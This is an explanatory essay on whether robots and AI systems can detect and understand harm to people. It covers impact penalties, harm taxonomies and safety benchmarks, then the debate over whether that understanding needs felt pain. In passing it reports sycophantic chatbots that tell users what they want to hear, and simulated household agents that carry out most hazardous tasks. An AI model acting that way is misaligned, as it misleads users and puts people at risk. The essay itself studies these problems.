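Weld and Etzioni's approach requires someone to list every condition worth protecting, and the conditions people forget are often important. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty that needs no list and discourages an agent from changing its environment too much. One of the best known is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli set out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020).

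The agent has its main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. It isn't meant to pursue the auxiliary goals, only to keep track of how well it could achieve them. Its adjusted reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)}\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$R$ is the reward for the task. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then pursued that goal. $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for the moment. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale keeps penalties comparable in different situations. Because the penalty uses absolute values, the agent loses reward for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, which should discourage it from acquiring power it doesn't need.

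Consider a hospital delivery robot with two auxiliary goals, reaching its charging dock and fetching a tray. The figures in this example are invented:

| Action | Dock | Tray | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Let a door lock behind it, cutting it off from the dock | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Knock over a patient, who falls clear of its route | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The robot gets a large penalty for the locked door, even though nobody is hurt. The penalty for the patient's fall is zero, even if the patient has broken a hip, because the robot can still reach the dock and fetch the tray as easily as before. If the patient had fallen across the corridor, the penalty would have been positive, but only because the patient would have been in the robot's way.

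The method can still prevent some harm. Turner and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds. In one, a figure paced back and forth between the agent and its goal, and the penalty kept the agent from running into the figure. Random goals can be sensitive to any detail of such a simple world, so removing the figure changed how well the agent could achieve some of them. A real hospital has far more details, and most details of a patient's health would not affect what a delivery robot could do.

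We could add a goal that depended directly on the patient's health, but the robot would then need a measure of health and a sensor for it, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Turner and colleagues wanted agents to avoid needless and irreversible changes, and a penalty on the locked door is correct for that purpose. They did not set out to measure harm to people.

### What "crush" and "poison" tell a machine to look for

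In *Machine Understanding of Harms*, Jebari and Greenberg (2026) take the opposite approach and try to spell out what each kind of harm involves. They start from what they call thick harm verbs, such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". "Poison" describes how something happened and also implies that it was bad for the victim, whereas "touch" describes an event without indicating whether it was bad.

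Jebari and Greenberg analyse such verbs to find the objects, properties, mechanisms and circumstances that a machine would have to track. Language models help with the analysis, but human analysts direct it. Here is how the method might work for two of their verbs, with details added for illustration:

| | Crush | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | a body part between two surfaces | a substance and someone who takes it in |
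| Properties | force, area, strength of the tissue | dose, toxicity, the person's weight and allergies |
| Mechanism | pressure damages tissue | a chemical disrupts the body's working |
| Circumstances | whether the person can pull free | whether it is a medicine, and who prescribed it |
| Timing | at once, though swelling may come later | minutes to years |

The table shows which sensors would help detect harm. A force sensor in a gripper could provide part of the evidence for crushing, but almost none for poisoning. A robot that handed someone the wrong bottle would need to read the label, know the person's allergies and perhaps check on them the next morning to detect the harm.

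The method produces a specification, and the paper demonstrates how analysts can write one. A robot given the information that force and tissue strength matter must still determine how strong the hand in its gripper is. The method is also more helpful for some verbs than others. "Betray" is as thick as "poison", but almost any action can be a betrayal, so analysing the verb identifies very little that a camera could detect. English also has no single verb for some harms, such as the injury to a passenger who falls because a bus brakes for a robot.

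Greenberg is also one of Hutler's co-authors, and the specifications are meant to contribute to the kind of harm ontology that team proposes. Hutler and colleagues want to connect this ontology to a camera that identifies the people and objects in a scene, an approach they call "moral vision". For example, a marble on the floor would count as a hazard for a toddler who might swallow it.

The robot would then have to decide whether to intervene. Hutler and colleagues think it may have to take the marble from the child, but should perhaps let a competent adult take a risk. They also regard some trade-offs, such as between using facial recognition and protecting privacy, as political questions for society to settle through democratic institutions. A better ontology could describe both sides of such a trade-off, but people would still have to choose between them.

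### How many harms are there?

Recent lists of the kinds of harm differ a good deal. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, distinguish more than 66 types in 11 categories. Six of the categories cover harm to individual people, and the other five cover harm to everything else, such as ecosystems, companies and political systems. *Agent DoG* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) sorts the harms done by AI agents into ten kinds. It lists the source of the risk and the way the agent failed separately, because older lists often mixed causes with consequences.

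The two taxonomies would treat some of the cases in earlier sections differently. Khan and Prithula list harm to animals under environmental harm, so a machine using their list could record the death of KitKat there. *Agent DoG* doesn't mention animals in its ten kinds of harm, but it does include "functional and opportunity harm", which covers opportunities missed because an agent failed to do its job. This comes close to treating withheld benefits as harms, and philosophers still dispute whether they are.

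Khan and Prithula also list things that can suffer harm, including dead people, plants, languages and planetary orbits. To defend their categories, they rated how strongly each of 11 ethical theories supports each one, and they report a statistically significant consensus for every category. The statistics add little, because the test checked only whether the average rating was above zero, and a positive result was almost certain. The averages they print fit a scale on which direct support counts as 3 and conditional support as 1, and no theory got less than 1 for any category.

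The categories are meant to be mutually exclusive, but fraud appears under both harms to companies and harms to individuals. A robot that helped a swindler empty a small business owner's account could log the harm under either heading or both. This overlap is a minor problem for detecting harm. The larger one is that a heading such as "mental health harm" describes a result to look for but not a sensor reading that would reveal it.

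### Asking models about injuries

Large language models are trained on many descriptions of accidents, so they may recognise dangers that nobody has listed. Researchers test this with sets of questions. The best known for robots is Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They used text and image generators to turn hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes into situations that a robot should avoid, and measured how often a model's judgements of what was desirable matched people's.

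The models also received "constitutions", or sets of written rules. A program generated some of these and then amended them to allow for exceptions. The best result was 84.3% agreement, higher than with no constitution or with rules written by people.

That is impressive for general rules, but it would be a weak basis for an alarm in an ordinary kitchen, where danger is rare. If only 10 of 1,000 decisions were dangerous, a household robot with that accuracy would flag about 155 harmless ones as dangerous.

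Text questions also describe much of what a model would otherwise have to perceive. A sentence such as "a toddler is reaching for the handle of a hot pan" identifies the child, the pan, the heat and the movement. A model watching a video has to detect all four before the child reaches the handle. A score on text is therefore a poor guide to performance on video.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, also of Google DeepMind, addressed this in a second version of the benchmark, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They used injury reports to generate realistic images and videos of safe situations becoming unsafe, and tested whether models perceived the risk and when they would intervene. They also tested whether models stayed within a particular robot's physical limits, such as the weight it can lift.

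A model that would easily recognize harm from a description can miss it even in a still picture. The best method PRONTO tried for its triage robots did little better than guessing at spotting severe bleeding in photographs, though any current language model could explain why such bleeding is dangerous.

Other researchers let models act in simulated homes, which shows whether a model's knowledge affects its actions. *SafeAgentBench*, by Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024), gave agents 750 household tasks, many of them hazardous. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions, and changing the language model that controlled an agent made little difference. *IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), contains 161 household scenes with 388 risks, and checks whether the agent takes each precaution at the right moment, such as turning off a stove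 before leaving the house. Prompting the agents to think about safety helped, but often stopped them from finishing the task.

These results come from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The gap between knowing about a danger and acting on it matters more than the exact scores. In these tests, a model that could explain why metal must not go in a microwave could not be relied on to refuse to put it there.

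The software for a simulated home contains a list of risks, much as DARPA's organisers had a script for each casualty, and an agent passes by avoiding those risks. If the agent did something harmful that the designers hadn't thought of, the simulation would record a success.

Hospital reports are a better source of unexpected harms, because they record accidents that happened to real people. But they cover only injuries that took someone to hospital. None of the passengers who fell on the bus in Tallinn asked for an ambulance, and a person frightened or humiliated by a robot every day may never see a doctor about it. A benchmark built from such reports will contain many burns and falls, but few harms that involve no physical injury.

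Almost all these questions are also about what might happen next. After an accident, a robot needs to judge from what its own sensors have just recorded whether the person on the floor is hurt. To test that, researchers would need recordings from robots that had injured people, along with medical findings for each of those people and for the many others the robots had touched without hurting. Crash researchers have collected similar records for cars over decades, yet the model in the Michigan trial could be tested on only nine severely injured drivers with hospital records.

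## Whether knowing about harm requires feeling

Suppose researchers did collect such recordings, and a robot learned from them to judge reliably whether the person on the floor was hurt. The robot could then detect harm and represent it internally. Some philosophers would still deny that it understood harm, because it had never felt any.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, defends this view. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences, so that it cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz imagines moral zombies, who protect strangers and betray friends as people do but never feel pity or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some respects, since they help to decide who gets hired or jailed and feel nothing about it. Her argument rests on three premises:

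1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, a being must know from experience what pain is like.
2. Machines do not feel anything.
3. Beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act morally. That takes feelings.

If the first two claims are true, a machine can classify harm without understanding it. If the third is also true, a machine can't act for moral reasons either, and so is not a moral agent. Véliz writes that for such a machine, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with a number for the importance of each. The danger scores in Winfield's robot fit that description well.

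### Knowing about pain without having felt it

Véliz argues that some experience of pleasure and pain is enough for people to want to relieve another person's pain, even if they have never felt that kind of pain themselves. Someone who has never given birth can want to relieve the pain of labour. In one of her examples, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie stops. Véliz doubts that it stopped for the reason the woman gave, since it has never felt pain.

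Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that the concept of pain includes more than how pain feels. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to work out its obligations. People who understand why an act is wrong can typically follow an explanation, put it in their own words and apply it to a similar case, and none of these abilities obviously requires feelings. A zombie that had them would also keep off the woman's hand, and could explain why to another zombie.

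Semler also questions how a little experience of pain could make so much difference. Having been sad does not enable Mel to understand what depression is like for someone else. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, yet people can understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer. These examples show that our understanding of others often does not come from experience. They are weaker evidence that a being could understand others without any experience at all, because Mel and everyone who worries about octopuses have felt some kind of pain. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could have it is partly speculative.

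Véliz also says that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. This was a fair description of the systems she discusses, such as those that select job candidates, but today's chatbots often change their answers when a user gives them an argument. A changed answer does not by itself show that the chatbot responded to the argument. Semler's test is whether an agent would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. A sycophantic chatbot fails this test when it tells users what they want to hear regardless of the reasons.

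### People born unable to feel pain

A rare genetic condition, congenital insensitivity to pain, leaves people unable to feel physical pain from birth. If people could recognise pain only by having felt it, those with the condition should be bad at judging other people's pain. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared their judgements with those of people who feel pain normally:

| What they judged | Result for people with the condition |
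|---|---|
| Spoken or written descriptions of painful situations | no difference |
| Faces expressing pain | very similar |
| Videos of painful events, with no visible or audible reaction | lower and more variable ratings, and weaker emotional reactions |

Their judgements from faces and videos also depended strongly on how empathetic they were, which was not true of the other group.

The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues later scanned the brains of people with and without the condition as they looked at images such as a finger caught in a pair of shears. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* reports that two regions associated with pain responded similarly in both groups, though Danziger had expected a huge difference. Higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions along the middle of the brain only in people with the condition. These regions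 help people take another person's perspective, according to the British Psychological Society, and the researchers thought the patients might be using them to make up for being unable to simulate the sensation. Danziger suggested that the patients may relate the physical pain they see to emotional pain of their own.

These studies show that people can recognise physical pain, and feel empathy for it, without having felt it themselves. They do not refute Véliz, because people with the condition have had many other unpleasant experiences, and no study could include a person who had never felt anything.

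The studies are more informative about where a lack of experience causes mistakes. People with the condition underestimated pain mainly when nobody reacted to it, and a robot will often face that situation, for instance when it hurts someone unconscious or stoical. Measurements could partly replace experience. A robot could use the pain thresholds of the volunteers in Mainz to estimate how much a squeeze hurts without seeing a face. But for many harms, such as being humiliated by a machine, nobody has comparable measurements.

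### Psychopathy and motivation

Véliz takes her premise about motivation from the philosopher David Hume. When we consider an act that would injure someone, we may flinch at the memory of physical pain, which helps to stop us. She compares machines with psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but show no genuine guilt or sympathy. She thinks psychopaths can't appreciate moral reasons, and so are not full moral agents.

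Véliz uses the case of psychopaths to argue that intelligence is not enough for moral understanding, and that moral emotions may be necessary as well as sensation. Psychopaths can feel pain, so their case can't show that a being without sensation lacks moral understanding. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But pain tolerance can't fully explain callousness, because people born unable to feel physical pain can still be empathetic.

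Semler distinguishes representing what another person feels from sharing the feeling. Psychopaths are good at representing others' feelings but poor at sharing them. They may understand that an act is wrong but not care, which would make them bad moral agents. Or their difficulties may come from poor control over their own decisions rather than from a lack of shared feeling.

Semler adds that many philosophers define a desire by its function, which is to combine with beliefs to produce action. On that definition, a machine could want people to be well off without feeling anything. It might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

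The comparison with psychopaths is more useful for predicting how a machine might behave than for judging what it could know. Someone who enjoys hurting people may be very good at noticing when they are hurt. Likewise, Vanderelst and Winfield's robot predicted outcomes just as accurately when its code made it work against the other player.

### Morality without a mind

Some philosophers think we can discuss the morality of machines without asking what they feel. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, call their approach "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system qualifies depends on which of its features we choose to describe. They then define morality as a threshold on those features. An agent is good if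 all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it.

For a robot arm, the feature might be contact force and the threshold 280 newtons, the limit for a brief blow to the hand. Inspectors could easily check whether the arm was "good" in this sense. But an arm holding a knife could stab someone without exceeding that limit. A threshold is useful only if whoever sets it already knows which features matter to the people the robot might hurt.

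In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen treat moral agency as a matter of degree. They describe a machine by how independently it acts and how sensitive it is to morally relevant facts, and it can have what they call functional morality without being a full moral agent. Semler draws on their idea of sensitivity and adds two requirements. Suppose Aleks could get home sooner by taking a path on which he would injure a bystander. To meet all three requirements, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against taking that path, and be able to change his route because of it. For Semler, it doesn't matter whether Aleks notices the danger by seeing the bystander or by hearing about it from someone else.

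Véliz objects that a programmed machine will respond to proxies for moral reasons. A robot told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccinations, but the robot would go wrong again in the next situation they had not foreseen. This is a serious problem for a planner that follows written conditions, like Weld and Etzioni's, but it is less clear how far it applies to a model that has learned from millions of examples. Semler replies that if nobody can write morality as a set of rules, that is a problem with how people program machines, and consciousness would not necessarily solve it.

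Véliz worries more that people will blame machines for harm to escape blame themselves. She thinks punishing a robot would only be for show, because being locked up is no loss to a robot that values nothing. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* similarly argues, against Floridi and Sanders, that designers are fully responsible for an agent whose controlling instructions cannot change.

Floridi and Sanders try to avoid this problem by separating accountability, which for them means being the source of a good or evil action, from responsibility, which also requires the right intentions. They could say the Cruise taxi was accountable for dragging the woman, but only people could be responsible. Véliz rejects the separation because she thinks calling something a moral agent already means holding it responsible. But she too would blame the people who built and ran the taxi. The two sides can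 therefore agree on whom to hold responsible for the crash while disagreeing about whether the taxi was a moral agent.

### Robots that react to damage

*Could a robot feel pain?* (Sharkey, 2024) reviews several attempts by engineers to give robots something like pain. Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin, who also worked on the DLR crash tests, built an "artificial robot nervous system" that turns a collision into a train of pulses. Different pulse rates represent different levels of pain, and each level triggers a protective reflex. At the highest level, the arm moves back from whatever hit it.

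Other robots learn from being hit. Hui Feng and Yi Zeng used a black object to strike the arm of Nao, a small humanoid robot. The blow activated a "pain" module, and the robot learned to associate the blow with the sight of the object. When its camera detected the object again, the robot moved out of the way. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney have made one robot react to "synthetic pain" that it sees in another.

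Minoru Asada, whose sensor makes a childlike robot wince at a hard touch, thinks such systems could lead to empathy. He proposes giving robots a nervous system that lets them feel pain and a second system that lets them notice the pain of others. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggest building robots that can be harmed and must keep their internal state within safe limits, as animals do. They expect that such a robot could develop an equivalent of feelings. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues propose that a robot's own vulnerability could be a basis for concern about others.

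These projects could produce three quite different things:

| | What the robot has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Damage signal | a warning that something has hit or may break the robot | Kuehn and Haddadin's reflexes |
| Model of another's damage | an estimate of what has happened to someone else | the robots in Sydney |
| Felt pain | an unpleasant experience | none that anyone has established |

A robot's damage signal reveals little about injuries to people. A steel gripper can crush a finger without damaging itself, so a robot that judged the finger by its own condition would miss the injury. Inferring another's damage from one's own works better between two similar robots. To estimate injuries to people, a robot needs data about human bodies, such as the injury map that Haddadin and his colleagues made from drop tests. A robot can use this map without having a damage signal of its own.

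Vulnerability might still help with motivation, but only if something makes harm to people matter to the robot. Otherwise the robot might protect only itself, like the version of Vanderelst and Winfield's assistant that scored outcomes only by how they affected itself.

### The case against robot pain

Sharkey argues that none of these robots feels pain. She compares their responses to simple animal reflexes, which can pull a body part away from danger without the animal feeling anything. Biologists examine an animal's nervous system and run experiments to find out whether it has more than reflexes.

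In experiments, Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon injected some trout with bee venom or vinegar, and injected others with harmless salt water or only handled them. The trout given venom or vinegar behaved as if in distress and reacted abnormally to changes in their tank. Morphine restored their normal behaviour, which suggests that they had been in pain, though some critics still explain the results as reflexes. Other signs of pain include guarding a wound, avoiding places where something hurt, and learning to take painkillers.

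Robots meet few of these criteria. They have no nervous system, and painkillers would have no effect on them. Sharkey points out that a living body maintains itself and produces its own parts, whereas a robot depends on parts made elsewhere. She finds no reason to think that current or near-future robots could feel pain, and no good reason to build ones that could. She worries that people who believed a robot had feelings might trust it to look after children or older people.

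John Danaher takes the opposite approach, arguing that if a robot behaves roughly like an animal whose suffering we already take seriously, we should give the robot the same moral status. He calls it a prejudice to insist on a biological body. If a woman discovered that her loving husband came from another galaxy, it would be cruel of her to decide that he no longer mattered.

Jilles Smids replies that we should consider all the evidence, including how a robot was made. If a robot dog yelps when someone kicks it, the most likely explanation is that its designers programmed it to yelp. Dental students already practise on a robot that yelps and grimaces when they poke it too hard, because its makers added these reactions to train dentists.

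Jeff Sebo focuses on what to do while we are uncertain whether a being has feelings. One approach he favours is to multiply the chance that it does by the moral weight it would have if it did. A robot with a 1% chance of suffering as a dog does would then count for a hundredth as much as a dog. It is hard to find a defensible figure for that chance.

Sharkey and Smids have the better case about today's robots, because we can explain a programmed reflex completely without mentioning pain. Sharkey's argument about what future robots could feel is weaker. A nervous system is good evidence that an animal can feel pain, but the lack of one in a machine doesn't rule out some other mechanism that could produce pain. Man and Damasio's proposal is partly an attempt to find such a mechanism.

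### Tests that could help

It would be easy to build a robot that passed the tests biologists use for pain in fish, even if it felt nothing. Feng and Zeng's Nao robot already learns to avoid what hit it, and a programmer could add a "painkiller" that turned down the damage signal. Behaviour that nobody had programmed or trained would be better evidence of pain. For example, a robot might unexpectedly start giving up battery charge to reach something whose only effect was to reduce its damage signal. A chatbot's claim to be in pain is weak evidence, because the chatbot has learned from many human descriptions of pain.

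Researchers could test whether a machine needs feelings to recognise harm by showing a model the kind of videos that people with congenital insensitivity to pain found difficult, then comparing its ratings with reports from people who had gone through the same events. If the model did as well as people who feel pain normally, including on injuries unlike any in its training, that would be evidence against Véliz's doubts about proxies, though she could still argue that it did not understand what it was rating.

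Researchers could test Asada's proposal by building two robots, identical except that only one has its own damage signal, and comparing how well each learns to notice that it has hurt a person. Sharkey does not mention such a comparison. If the robot with the signal did better, the signal would be useful for detecting harm, whether or not the robot felt anything.
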